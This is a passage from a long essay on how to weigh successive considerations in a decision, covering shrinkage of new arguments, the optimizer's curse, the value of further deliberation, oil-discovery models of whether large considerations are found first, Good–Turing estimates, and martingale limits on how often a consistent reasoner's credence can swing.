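Suppose the present estimate is +5 and a new argument seems to be worth −8. Suppose also that the true effects of such arguments average zero with a spread of 4, and that first impressions of them are typically wrong by 4. Then α is 0.5, the argument counts for −4, and the estimate falls to +1 rather than −3. If first impressions were typically wrong by only 2, α would be 0.8, the argument would count for −6.4, and the verdict would reverse. Some rungs may therefore exist only because someone took a new argument at face value.

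The discount has to reflect how carefully people have examined each argument. If the prior guess is zero and every argument on the ladder gets the same discount, the total shrinks but its sign never changes. The latest argument usually deserves the largest discount because it has had the least scrutiny.

An argument that would overturn all the earlier reasoning, like the hiker's loose magnet, needs a different calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability. With the stakes from the earlier nanotechnology example, +10 if the argument is wrong and −20 if it is right, the conclusion reverses only if we think the argument has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

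### The optimizer's curse

Exaggeration gets worse when people choose among estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to come first when its error is favorable. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a spread of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

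The curse is weaker when the options really differ, but not as weak as Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original paper put the average disappointment at 0.22 when the true values are one unit apart. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. People are disappointed by that much on average even though they choose the best option 73% of the time.

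A single yes-or-no decision is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the true values of projects average zero and have the same spread as the errors in the estimates. If a foundation approves every project with a positive estimate, the approved projects will deliver half of their estimated value.

Yet each approval was the best decision given what the foundation knew. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describing the curse as an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. If all the options are equally uncertain and share the same prior guess, shrinkage lowers their estimates but doesn't change their order.

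Shrinkage can change the order when some options are more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. The number of lives each would save per million dollars averaged zero, with a spread of 100. The errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 for the 15 well-studied projects and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. With shrinkage, α is 0.8 for the well-studied projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. The corrected ranking put a well-studied project first 90% of the time and did better than either of the other two strategies.

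The simulation works so well because titotal chose the spreads and so knew them. titotal also assumed that speculative projects are no better on average, and no more varied in their true effects, than well-studied ones. If the speculative projects' true effects varied four times as much, their α would be the same as the others'. Real evaluators see only a mixture of true differences and errors. The charity evaluator GiveWell does not correct explicitly for the curse, but multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the original findings would not hold up. *The best cause will disappoint you* calls this at most a partial solution.

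An earlier attempt shows how much can depend on the prior guess. In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Lewis (writing as Thrasymachus, 2014) started from a GiveWell estimate that malaria nets save a year of healthy life for $45, or 2,222 years per $100,000. Assuming that GiveWell's estimates capture 90% of the real variation, Lewis took the logarithm of 2,222, multiplied it by 0.9 and converted the result back. The corrected cost was $97, more than twice the original.

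But the answer depends on the unit. The same steps applied to years per million dollars give about $122. Multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 pulls the estimate towards one year of healthy life per unit of money, so choosing a unit in effect means choosing a prior guess. If the prior guess were that the average project saves a year for $1,000, the corrected cost of the nets would be about $61.

The problem is far worse for more speculative estimates. Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, assumed that estimates for a charity trying to build friendly AI capture only 10% of the real variation. He calculated that such a charity would have to promise more than 10^25 years of healthy life per dollar to compete with malaria nets. With a unit of a million dollars, the requirement becomes about 10^33. He offered the comparison as an illustration and warned that people could use such discounts to rationalize their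 prejudices.

People on a deliberation ladder can estimate the right discount only from their own record. If arguments that at first seemed to be worth 10 turned out to be worth 4 on average, α for the next one should probably be about 0.4. Keeping such a record requires writing down how large each argument seems before examining it, which few people do.

### What one more rung is worth

Suppose the corrected estimate of an action's value is m, doing nothing is worth zero, and the next consideration will change the estimate by an amount with an average of zero and a spread of τ. Someone who decides now gets m if it is positive, and otherwise zero. Someone who waits for the next consideration can act only if the new estimate is positive. The average gain from waiting is

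τφ(m/τ) − |m|Φ(−|m|/τ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For m = 1 and τ = 2, this is 2 × 0.352 − 1 × 0.309, or about 0.40. The next consideration has a 31% chance of reversing the verdict. When it does, it saves the person from a loss of about 1.3 on average, and when it doesn't, it is worth nothing because they would have acted anyway.

The value of the next rung depends on m as well as τ. If τ is 2, the next rung is worth 0.80 when m is zero, but only 0.004 when m is 5. A rung can also be worth little when the chance of a reversal is nearly even. If m is zero and τ is 0.01, the next consideration is as likely as not to make the action look harmful, but finding it is worth only 0.004 because so little is at stake.

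A rung that is worth little on its own can still start a valuable investigation. At m = 5 and τ = 2, sixteen more considerations would together have a spread of 8 and be worth about 1.3, or 0.08 each, which is twenty times the value of the first one alone. Someone who stops because the next argument is unlikely to change the verdict may therefore stop too soon.

The formula also assumes a bell curve. Suppose m is 5, past corrections have all been small, and there is a 1% chance that the next consideration would move the estimate by 1,000 in one direction or the other. There is then a 0.5% chance that it would show the action to be enormously harmful, so learning it before acting is worth about 5, as much as the action itself. A spread calculated only from the small past corrections would put that value near zero.

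### When further thought would change little

In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Lewis (2023) argues that people should stop deliberating when more thought would change their credence too little to be worth the delay, not when they feel confident enough, as they often do. Someone may have a credence of 50% both that a coin will land heads and that it will rain tomorrow. A weather forecast could easily move their credence in rain to 90%, but nothing they can look up will change their credence in heads, so if they waited to feel confident about the coin, they would wait forever.

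Lewis illustrates the rule with someone whose credence that they should go to medical school is 0.6. They expect a gap year of reflection to move it by about 0.2, with a 30% chance that they will decide against medicine, so the year may be worthwhile. Afterwards their credence is 0.58, and they expect another year to move it by only 0.05. There is still a 42% chance that medical school is the wrong choice, but only a 6% chance that another year would change their mind, so they should go to medical school.

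Suppose medical school is better than the alternative by an amount G if it is the right choice and worse by G if it is the wrong one. The formula for one more rung then gives a value of about 0.08G for the first year of reflection and about 0.002G for the second. If a year's delay means losing 0.02G, only the first year of reflection is worth the delay.

People can estimate how much further their credence will move by looking at how much it has moved already. If a planning document has grown from 10 pages to 30 without changing their mind, another 20 pages probably won't either. If one conversation with an employee changed their view of a job, a few more may be worth having. In the hardest case, confidence keeps swinging between, say, 40% and 70%. Lewis suggests deciding once the swings have clearly stopped getting smaller. The person's opinion will probably be different next month, but there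 is no reason to expect it to be better.

This advice is sensible for choosing a career, where many people have faced similar decisions and rarely met an argument that changed everything. It is riskier where considerations have heavy tails, because one would then expect a long run of minor considerations before the next enormous one.

Trying an option can also teach more than thinking about it. A few months in a job may settle what a year of reflection could not, and Lewis recommends postponing any evaluation until the trial ends. A trial doesn't work for choices that are hard to reverse, and it needs colleagues' agreement if they depend on the person staying. When a choice could harm other people, one person's settled opinion may not be enough to justify it.

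### What a long deliberation suggests

Time spent without reaching a decision can be evidence. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a person who chooses between two options without knowing how good either is. The person keeps receiving noisy information about both, but each moment of delay reduces the person's payoff by the same amount. The best policy is to stop when the difference between the two estimated values passes a threshold, which falls steadily towards zero over time.

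The value of further study falls for two reasons. The more information people already have, the less any new piece changes their estimates. And if the options still look alike after a long time, they probably are alike, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference. Suppose there are two options whose values each have a spread of 1 at the start, and each hour of study gives one reading of each value, with an error of 1. After 99 hours the spread is 0.1. If the estimates are then equal, tossing a coin gives a result about 0.06 worse on average than choosing the better option, compared with 0.56 worse at the start.

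In the model, people who decide sooner are more often right on average, despite having less information. Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by selection. People stop early when the evidence happens to be clear, which happens more often when one option is much better. Many laboratory experiments find that slower choices are less accurate, and *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports evidence consistent with the model from players choosing moves in a board game. These findings don't imply that hurrying makes people more accurate, because if an experimenter forced them to stop at a fixed time, later decisions would be better.

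In the model, long deliberation is reassuring only if the person doesn't know how much is at stake. If they know that one option is much better but not which one, the threshold for deciding stays constant. Evidence that is still balanced after a long time then doesn't suggest that the options are close, and the person is no nearer to a decision than at the start. A decision about a technology that will either prevent or cause a catastrophe is more like this case than like a choice between two snacks.

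Deliberation ladders also differ from the model in what each step adds. Each hour of study in the model gives a new reading of the same quantity, while each consideration in a random walk is a separate part of the total. If a hundred considerations of equal size have nearly canceled out and a hundred more remain, the final total still has a spread ten times that of a single consideration. Long indecision therefore suggests that little is at stake only if the remaining considerations are small.

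### Acting in the meantime

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared the problem to chess. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores the position with a simple rule that counts pieces and adds something for mobility, a safe king and control of the center. He proposed a similar rule for altruists, to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity, and then looked for more specific things that usually help, such as wisdom and international cooperation. To be useful, such a goal has to be concrete enough that people can tell whether an action promotes it, which rules out "maximize expected value." There also has to be good reason to think that promoting it is good, which rules out "maximize the number of people in this room."

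The comparison makes the altruist's estimates look more reliable than they are, because the weights in a chess program come from many finished games, while nobody has seen how a civilization like ours turns out.

Bostrom advised people who suspect that they have missed crucial considerations to avoid acting hastily, especially in irrevocable ways, and to invest in analysis to find what is missing. The formula for one more rung supports both recommendations. At m = 1 and τ = 2, an irrevocable act is worth 1 now, while waiting for the next consideration is worth 1.40 minus what is lost by the delay. A positive estimate is therefore not enough to justify an irrevocable act. If people can easily undo the act, they can go ahead at once and keep most of the benefit of learning more.

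Uncertainty about morality needs a different approach. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and doing what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. An argument that reverses one theory's conclusion then changes only how that theory's delegates vote.

He also suggested that people who are partly selfish and partly altruistic might give more weight to their selfish or near-term aims until their altruistic reasoning settles. This is harder to defend, because an unstable sign doesn't reduce an altruistic estimate that already allows for missing considerations. The advice makes sense if speculative altruistic estimates need heavy shrinkage and near-term ones don't, which is often true, but then the shrinkage justifies the change rather than the reversals.

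The last item on the list was building civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining power and more on how people are inclined to use it. Bostrom called this robustly desirable but admitted that a crucial consideration could show that it was wrong.

The same is true of the rest of the list. Analysis of how a technology could cause a catastrophe might teach somebody how to cause one. A civilization that is better at reaching agreement might agree on a mistake and enforce it everywhere. But a reversal is equally possible for every alternative, including doing nothing, so the mere possibility is no reason to prefer one of them. Until someone finds an argument against building the capacity to deliberate, or a reason to expect one, there is no reason to revise the estimate in its favor.

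The prospect of more reversals also makes it more valuable to avoid irrevocable acts. If the spread of the next change doubles from 2 to 4, the gain from waiting rises from 0.40 to 1.15. But this advice doesn't help when waiting can also do irrevocable harm. People may die during a delay in developing a medicine, or a rival may use the time to build something that nobody can undo. In such cases people have to compare the options that each choice would close off.

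## Whether the largest considerations are found first

The calculations so far rest on an assumption about how large later considerations are compared with earlier ones. Checking it requires knowing how people find considerations. If they usually find the largest ones early, later ones can rarely outweigh them, and the verdict soon stops changing. But people may stop before reaching the most important reversals if they usually find minor considerations first.

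### A model of the order of discovery

Suppose three considerations of sizes 9, 3 and 1 bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to favor or oppose the action. The largest outweighs the other two combined, so it always determines the final verdict.

If three considerations have sizes 9, 3 and 1, and the chance of finding each one next is proportional to its size, the largest is found first with probability 9/13, or 69%. If size doesn't affect the chance, the probability is 33%. If the chance is inversely proportional to size, perhaps because the largest considerations are the most abstract, the weights are 1/9, 1/3 and 1, and the largest is found first only 8% of the time.

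| Chance of coming next | Largest comes first | Average number of reversals | First verdict is also the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 69% | 0.16 | 85% |
| Same for all | 33% | 0.42 | 67% |
| Inversely proportional to size | 8% | 0.72 | 54% |

One formula covers all three cases. The chance that a consideration of size a comes next is

a^β ÷ (the sum of a^β over everything not yet found)

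where β is 1 in the first row, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. As β increases, the order of discovery gets closer to the exact order of size.

The order in which things were found is therefore evidence about β. The order 9, 3, 1 has a probability of 52% if β is 1, 17% if β is 0 and 2% if β is −1, so observing it gives good reason to doubt that β is −1. But this method works only when the sizes are known. Petroleum engineers routinely estimate the size of an oil field, whereas the size of an argument is hard to estimate.

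### Oil fields

Oil explorers have long believed that the big finds in an area tend to come early. Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt (1975), in *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery*, modelled this mathematically for a "play", a group of oil or gas pools with similar geology. They assumed that most pools are small and a few are enormous, with the logarithms of their sizes forming a bell curve. They also assumed that the chance of finding a particular pool next is its size divided by the total size of all the undiscovered pools, which is the formula above with β = 1. Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, mentions a comparison with throwing darts at a board on which larger pools cover more area.

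In simulations by Kaufman and colleagues, the first few discoveries were far larger than the average pool, and sizes then fell steeply at first and more slowly later. With the spread of sizes they used, the first discovery in a play with a very large number of pools would average about 20 times the mean pool size. Barouch and Kaufman (1976), in *Oil and gas discovery modelled as sampling proportional to random size*, derived an exact formula for the decline. For the three considerations above, the first, second and third finds average 7, 4.2 and 1.8.

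Later researchers let β vary, because size is not the only thing that makes a pool easy to find. *The Application of Successive Sampling Models for Hydrocarbon Resource Assessment* (1990) compared three models of this kind on simulated data, with β set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For pools of sizes 9, 3 and 1, the largest would come first 43%, 52% and 61% of the time, respectively.

Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, estimated how many oil fields remained to be found. Norway had found 52 of an estimated 56 large fields, but only 24 of about 88 small ones. The UK had found 99 of about 100 large fields and 162 of about 208 small ones.

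These figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. Fiévet and colleagues assumed that discovery is proportional to size, so their estimates don't independently test that. They also set the boundary between large and small fields at 50 million barrels partly to keep recent discoveries out of the large group. Some of the small fields may also be old discoveries that companies didn't think were worth developing at the time.

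### Asteroids and mammals

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, looked for the same pattern in science. The average diameter of newly found asteroids fell by about 2.5% a year between 1802 and 2008, halving roughly every 28 years. An exponential curve accounts for 93% of the variation. The average weight of newly described mammals fell at almost the same rate, 2.6% a year between 1760 and 2003, but the curve accounts for only 31% of the variation. Biologists described large mammals late, or small ones early, often enough that the trend is a poor predictor of the average weight in any particular year.

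Arbesman assumed that larger objects are easier to find, and noted that the decline for mammals may be partly because most mammals are small. Better instruments could also contribute to such declines. A more sensitive telescope lowers the average size of the asteroids found each year by adding faint ones, even if astronomers still find as many large ones as before.

A bigger problem with using animals to learn about arguments is that an animal's weight affects how easy it is to notice but has little bearing on how much its discovery matters. A large oil field, by contrast, is both easier to hit and worth more. An argument is easy to notice when it is concrete, familiar and closely connected to the goal, and it is large when it would change the estimate a great deal, so how easy it is to notice can differ from how large it is. Everyone can see that cheaper computer chips are useful, but Bostrom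 thinks this benefit is small compared with their effect on AI.

There is still some reason to expect β to be positive for arguments. People look hardest for the considerations that would matter most, and a consideration with large effects usually has many consequences, any of which might lead someone to it. But the link between size and ease of discovery is probably weaker than for oil.

### New concepts and new tools

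The largest finds can come late even when people tend to find large things first, as happened with oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico. BOEM, the US agency that manages offshore oil and gas leasing, ranks 1,336 fields there by their original reserves. Companies found the three largest in 1989, 1998 and 2002, in water between 3,300 and 4,900 feet deep. The biggest, Mars-Ursa, originally held about three times as much as the largest shallow-water field.

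In water less than 1,000 feet deep, however, companies had found nine of the ten largest fields by 1962, and they found the other, the largest of the ten, in 1971. Companies did tend to find the big fields first among those they could reach. Someone who studied the shallow-water record in 1980 would have concluded that the best discoveries were over. That was true of shallow water, but some of the Gulf's best discoveries were still to come in deeper water.

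Kaufman describes a similar dispute over the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. One group of geologists drew conclusions about the sizes of oil fields from the steady rate at which companies kept finding small ones. Their critics replied that the basin was a poor test, because companies were gaining access to deeper rock just as the shallower parts were running out. *Forecasting petroleum discoveries in sparsely drilled areas* (1988) notes that the usual decline methods do not easily handle exploration that is spreading to new areas and depths. After separating the effect of this expansion from that of depletion in Nigeria, it forecast that a second round of drilling as large as the first would find 68% less petroleum per well.

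New ideas, like new equipment, can open up new areas to search. Kaufman and colleagues remark that a play often begins "with a stroke of geologic insight". Their formula describes what follows the insight, and they did not try to predict the insight itself with it. Likewise, *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) points out that new ways of separating compounds led chemists to new elements, and new telescopes led astronomers to new asteroids.

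Some arguments also can't be made until a concept they depend on exists. Nobody could calculate the expected value of a vote before mathematicians developed probability theory, or worry about a hardware overhang before there were computers. Other arguments, however large, can only be made after earlier ones, as with the seventh rung of Bostrom's voting ladder.

If arguments resemble oil in this respect, they should get smaller for a while within each new area, then jump in size when somebody opens the next. A run of shrinking corrections would then show that people had nearly exhausted their present concepts, but not how many more concepts there are.

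### The case that large considerations come late

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do as much good as possible for the distant future. The most important consideration was probably the benefits of science, which made it enormously valuable for the scientific and industrial revolutions to happen sooner. But they might never have thought of that and instead supported the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that we may be in a similar position.

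A commenter in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question session on an effective altruism forum, added the example of gunpowder. The alchemists who developed it were seeking eternal life and presumably had no idea it would lead to guns. The commenter argued that a test of how well people foresee the distant future should look back about a thousand years, because a movement as young as effective altruism has too short a record.

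The session was about a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we are unaware of too much to judge whether our actions make the distant future better. In one essay he describes how an altruist's concerns typically grow. The altruist starts with global poverty, then notices that farmed animals outnumber people, and then that wild animals greatly outnumber farmed ones. Next, the altruist considers the beings who may live in the far future, since they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Finally, the altruist learns of decision theories on which our choices matter for what similar reasoners do in places we cannot physically affect, and starts to consider beings in other universes, who could be vastly more numerous still.

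β would be negative if this were the usual order of discovery. But this is the order in which one person learns about ideas others already had, and people tend to introduce newcomers to the familiar ideas first. The story also leaves out any population that turned out to be smaller than the one before.

A consideration's size also depends on how much an action affects each being, as well as on the number of beings. The effect on each may be tiny for beings in the far future and unknowable for those in other universes. A larger effect reverses the verdict only if it supports the opposite conclusion. Another participant in the session could not think of any past reversal that came from reasoning about other universes.

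In 2014, Bostrom thought that some of the key tools for finding crucial considerations were new and not yet exhausted. This is a reason to expect more large discoveries, but only for a while. In a newly opened oil region, big finds come early and then become rarer. Similarly, if Bostrom was right and nobody has found an equally powerful tool since, large new considerations should have become rarer after 2014.

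### Refinements or new ideas?

Ben West, who was already attending effective altruism conferences in 2015, reported something like this during the 2026 session. West recalled that people used to talk a great deal about crucial considerations and about "Cause X", a hypothetical cause more important than any yet known, but had mostly stopped. West had heard some new material on unusual decision theories and on risks of suffering on a vast scale, but most of the conference discussion seemed to be a more precise version of what people were discussing in 2016. People had learned more about which of their existing hypotheses were true and had added few new ones.

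West also questioned DiGiovanni's examples of reversals. DiGiovanni had suggested that campaigns to get people to eat less beef were one of the clearest. These may do harm if people switch to smaller animals such as chickens, since it takes many more of them to produce the same amount of meat. But West remembered reading about this problem in a 2007 post. Another example was early campaigning about the dangers of AI, which may have drawn ambitious people into building it. West pointed out that Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for this kind of risk in 2011, and that somebody had raised it in 2015 as an objection to MIRI, an AI safety institute. West thought people had misjudged a risk they knew about, rather than failed to think of it.

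DiGiovanni replied that many of these were arguably cases of "coarse awareness", in which people knew in general terms that their work might backfire but gave the possibility too little weight because they had not thought through the specific ways it could happen. He therefore counted them as evidence for a pessimistic induction, the inference that present verdicts will probably fail because past ones did.

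West is more convincing about how often new ideas appear, but DiGiovanni's reply matters more for how long a verdict will last. A verdict can reverse because somebody finds a new consideration or because somebody learns that an old one is much larger than it looked. Similarly, Kaufman notes that oil companies know a field's size precisely only late in its productive life, so they may find the largest field first and take decades to realize that it is the largest. How long a verdict will last therefore also depends on whether estimates of the known considerations have stopped changing much, which West's recollections don't settle.

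They are also one person's impression of what people discuss at conferences. West acknowledged that the movement might be bad at this kind of research, or that the next big discovery might not have happened yet. Oil models avoid part of this difficulty by counting discoveries per well drilled instead of per year. The lack of new causes is weak evidence that there are none if people stopped talking about Cause X because they stopped looking for it, but much stronger evidence, at least about what their present methods can find, if they looked as hard as before and found little.

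West thought the medieval example less compelling than it first appears, partly because research on historical events generally finds that their lasting effects are weaker than people imagine. Even a dramatic medieval mistake might therefore have mattered less to later centuries than the story implies. But he agreed that the movement might still find reversals, even though it has found none so far.

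### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often new kinds of things will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of items seen

Suppose 40 people each give their main argument about a proposed policy. The arguments fall into 15 kinds, six of which came from only one person each. The chance that the next person will give a new kind of argument is about 6/40, or 15%. This is because if we set aside each of the 40 arguments in turn and compared it with the other 39, it would be a new kind in six cases.

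Suppose that after 80 answers only two kinds have come up just once. The estimate is now 2/80, or 2.5%, so most further interviews will produce repeats. A long enough series of interviews may well still turn up a new kind. *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas* (2025) calculates the chance of finding at least one new species in a further sample, which approaches certainty as the sample grows. Being nearly certain that some new argument exists is therefore a poor reason to wait for it.

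The Good–Turing formula uses only counts, so it gives the frequency of new considerations but not their size. Suppose someone's present estimate is 50. The 15% chance of a new argument hardly matters if the argument would move that estimate by 1 unit, but it matters more than everything they have heard so far if the argument would move it by 1,000 units.

Oil again shows that the most common discoveries can matter little. Fiévet and colleagues calculate that if the distribution of large fields in Norway and the UK continued down to fields of one million barrels, there would be 10 to 100 times as many fields of that size as companies know about. Explorers could keep finding them for decades. But at $100 a barrel, fields smaller than about 10 million barrels are not worth developing.

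The six arguments mentioned by only one person each are a rough guide to how much the undiscovered arguments matter. If most of the six are trivial, the undiscovered ones may be too, but if several would change the verdict, interviewing more people is worthwhile. The guide is rough because an argument that one person in 40 thinks of may be quite unlike one that nobody has thought of.

The estimate also assumes that the answers are independent and that the range of possible answers stays the same. If all 40 people read the same forum, they will repeat one another, and the estimate will be too low for someone who thinks independently. A new concept changes the range. A survey of medieval altruists might have found hardly any arguments that came up only once, which would have put the estimated chance of a new one close to zero. The estimate would have missed the case for speeding up science,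 which none of them could yet make.

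## Why a consistent reasoner cannot keep changing sides

The number and size of the remaining considerations vary by subject. But on any subject, the rules of probability limit how often a credence can swing widely, as long as the reasoner follows those rules and starts with a complete list of possibilities.

### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

In the earlier nanotechnology example, someone has a credence of 0.6 that funding does good, and waits to see whether a laboratory publishes a safety plan. In 100 such cases, the laboratory publishes a plan in 40, and funding does good in 30 of those, so publication raises the credence to 0.75. In the other 60 cases it doesn't publish, and funding does good in 30 of those, so the credence falls to 0.5. The weighted average of the two results is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before the news. They match exactly because sorting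 the cases into two groups doesn't change the total number in which funding does good.

This works for any evidence. If Mₙ is the credence after n pieces of evidence, then

average of Mₙ₊₁, given everything known so far = Mₙ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a low chance of strong evidence on one side must balance a high chance of weak evidence on the other. For example, someone with a credence of 0.8 who sees a 10% chance of news that would lower it to 0.35 should raise it to 0.85 if that news doesn't come.

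People who expect to change their minds tomorrow should change them today. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that funding does good, but is sure that tomorrow's lecture will raise it to 0.8. Today they think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if funding does good, and tomorrow they will think 80 cents is fair. Anyone who buys the ticket from them today and sells it back tomorrow makes 20 cents without risk.

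This assumes they expect the lecture to persuade them for good reasons. They should instead plan to discount the lecture if the lecturer convinces every audience whether or not the claim is true.

### Foreseeing the next rung

Suppose successive arguments have taken someone's credence that an action does good to 0.7, then 0.3, then back to 0.7. They think there is an 80% chance that the next argument will return it to 0.3, and a 20% chance that it will leave it at 0.7. The expected value of their next credence is 0.38, so their credence should be 0.38 already. If they are certain that their credence will be 0.3 tomorrow and 0.7 the day after, no credence today is consistent, because today's credence would have to equal both.

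People can still know which way the next argument will point if they are looking for objections, since any they find will count against the action. If their credence that the action is right is 0.7, and they have a 25% chance of finding an objection that would lower it to 0.4, an unsuccessful search should raise it to 0.8. People who lower their credence when they find an objection, but never raise it when they fail to find one, will drift towards rejecting everything.

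### How unlikely large swings are

If a consistent reasoner's credence is now 0.2, the chance that it ever reaches 0.8 is at most 1/4. Suppose the reasoner stops listening to arguments as soon as its credence reaches 0.8 or more. Stopping doesn't change the average, so the final credence still averages 0.2. If P is the chance of reaching 0.8, those cases contribute at least 0.8 × P to the average. The other cases contribute at least zero, because a credence can't be negative. So 0.8 × P is at most 0.2, and P is at most 1/4.

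The chance that a consistent reasoner's probability for a claim ever rises from p to q is at most p/q. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give the example of a move from 5% to 100%, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The same limit applies in reverse. A credence of 0.8 that an action does good is a credence of 0.2 that it doesn't, so the chance of falling from 0.8 to 0.2 is also at most 1/4. If an argument raises the credence past 0.8, to 0.9, a return to 0.2 is even less likely. The limit applies to each swing whatever came before, so the chance of six further swings is at most (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096.

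| Swings between | Chance of one more, at most | Three more | Six more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 11% | 0.1% | 1 in 531,441 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 25% | 1.6% | 1 in 4,096 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 43% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 67% | 30% | 8.8% |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 96% | 89% | 79% |

These are the chances the reasoner would calculate in advance from their own credences. Repeated large swings are therefore a reason to suspect that someone is updating badly or started with the wrong assumptions, but small swings around 0.5 are unremarkable.

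### Doob's theorems

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a more general limit. Let Uₙ(a, b) be the number of times that a martingale rises from a or below to b or above in its first n steps. Doob's upcrossing inequality is

average of Uₙ(a, b) ≤ average of (a − Mₙ)⁺ ÷ (b − a)

where (a − Mₙ)⁺ is how far the latest value lies below a, or zero if it doesn't.

In the MIT lecture notes *Martingales II*, Polyanskiy proves this by treating the martingale as the price of a share. A trader buys one share when the price is at or below a, and sells it when the price reaches b or above. Each completed rise earns at least b − a. The trader may be left with one unsold share, losing at most (a − Mₙ)⁺ on it. But no strategy makes a profit on average when the expected change in price is always zero. The average earnings from completed rises therefore can't exceed the average loss on the unsold share.

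A credence is never below zero, so the loss is at most a. The average number of rises is therefore at most a/(b − a), however many arguments the person hears. This bound is one third for rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and 24.5 for rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

Doob's convergence theorem follows. If the average size of Mₙ stays below some fixed limit, then with probability 1

Mₙ → M∞ as n → ∞

where M∞ is a finite final value. A bounded sequence that never settled would have to cross the gap between some pair of fractions infinitely often. The inequality shows that this has probability zero for any one pair, and there are few enough pairs (mathematicians say countably many) that the total probability is still zero. Credences always lie between 0 and 1, so a consistent reasoner's credence settles with probability 1.

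### What settling leaves open

A consistent reasoner's credence approaches 0 or 1 if the evidence eventually determines the answer. Otherwise it may settle at 0.5, leaving the reasoner with no verdict.

The verdict can keep reversing forever. Suppose someone's credence goes from 0.51 to 0.495 to 0.5025, and continues this way, each time landing on the other side of 0.5 and half as far from it. When it is 0.51, there can be a 97% chance that the next argument will lower it to 0.495, provided there is a 3% chance of an argument that would raise it to 1. If each later step follows the same pattern, the person has about a 94% chance of changing sides at every step. They can predict almost every reversal and still be consistent, because the predictable moves are tiny. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, these reversals hardly matter.

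Doob's theorem also doesn't give a time by which credence must settle. Someone's credence may stay at 0.8 for ten thousand arguments and then fall to 0.2. The limit of 1/4 on the chance of such a fall covers the whole future, and it doesn't shrink just because a long time has passed without a reversal.

### From credences to expected values

A consistent reasoner's estimate of an action's expected value is also a martingale, but the limits on large swings depend on the fixed scale from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin imagine an estimate moving back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 many times. Such swings are rare if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, but they can be very common if outcomes range from −1,000 to 1,000. The sign of an expected value can therefore reverse more often than one might expect from the table.

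The number of considerations that can change the estimate this much is still limited if the person's uncertainty about the true value is finite. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared changes in an estimate add up, on average, to the reduction in the variance of that uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. If each consideration changes the estimate with a standard deviation of 2, it reduces the variance by 4 on average, so there can be at most 25 such considerations.

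A consistent reasoner's estimates of one fixed quantity therefore can't follow an endless random walk with steps of constant spread. Such a walk is a martingale, but its average size grows without limit, so Doob's convergence theorem doesn't apply. If the quantity has finite variance, later changes in the estimate must shrink quickly enough for the estimate to settle.

### Arguments instead of facts

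These results assume a reasoner with no arguments left to discover, but most rungs on a deliberation ladder are new arguments. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Newton's equations didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. When Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, the old observations became strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian would have considered the theory from the start and raised its probability as soon as the observations came in.

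Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, drops this assumption. It treats a credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if a statement is true, so at a credence of 0.5 anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow deductive process outputs theorems as it proves them.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents every day once the proof appeared.

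In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this requirement. It combines all the efficient traders into one, giving each a limited budget, and then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The total gain over all days is therefore at most a dollar.

### Buying low and selling high

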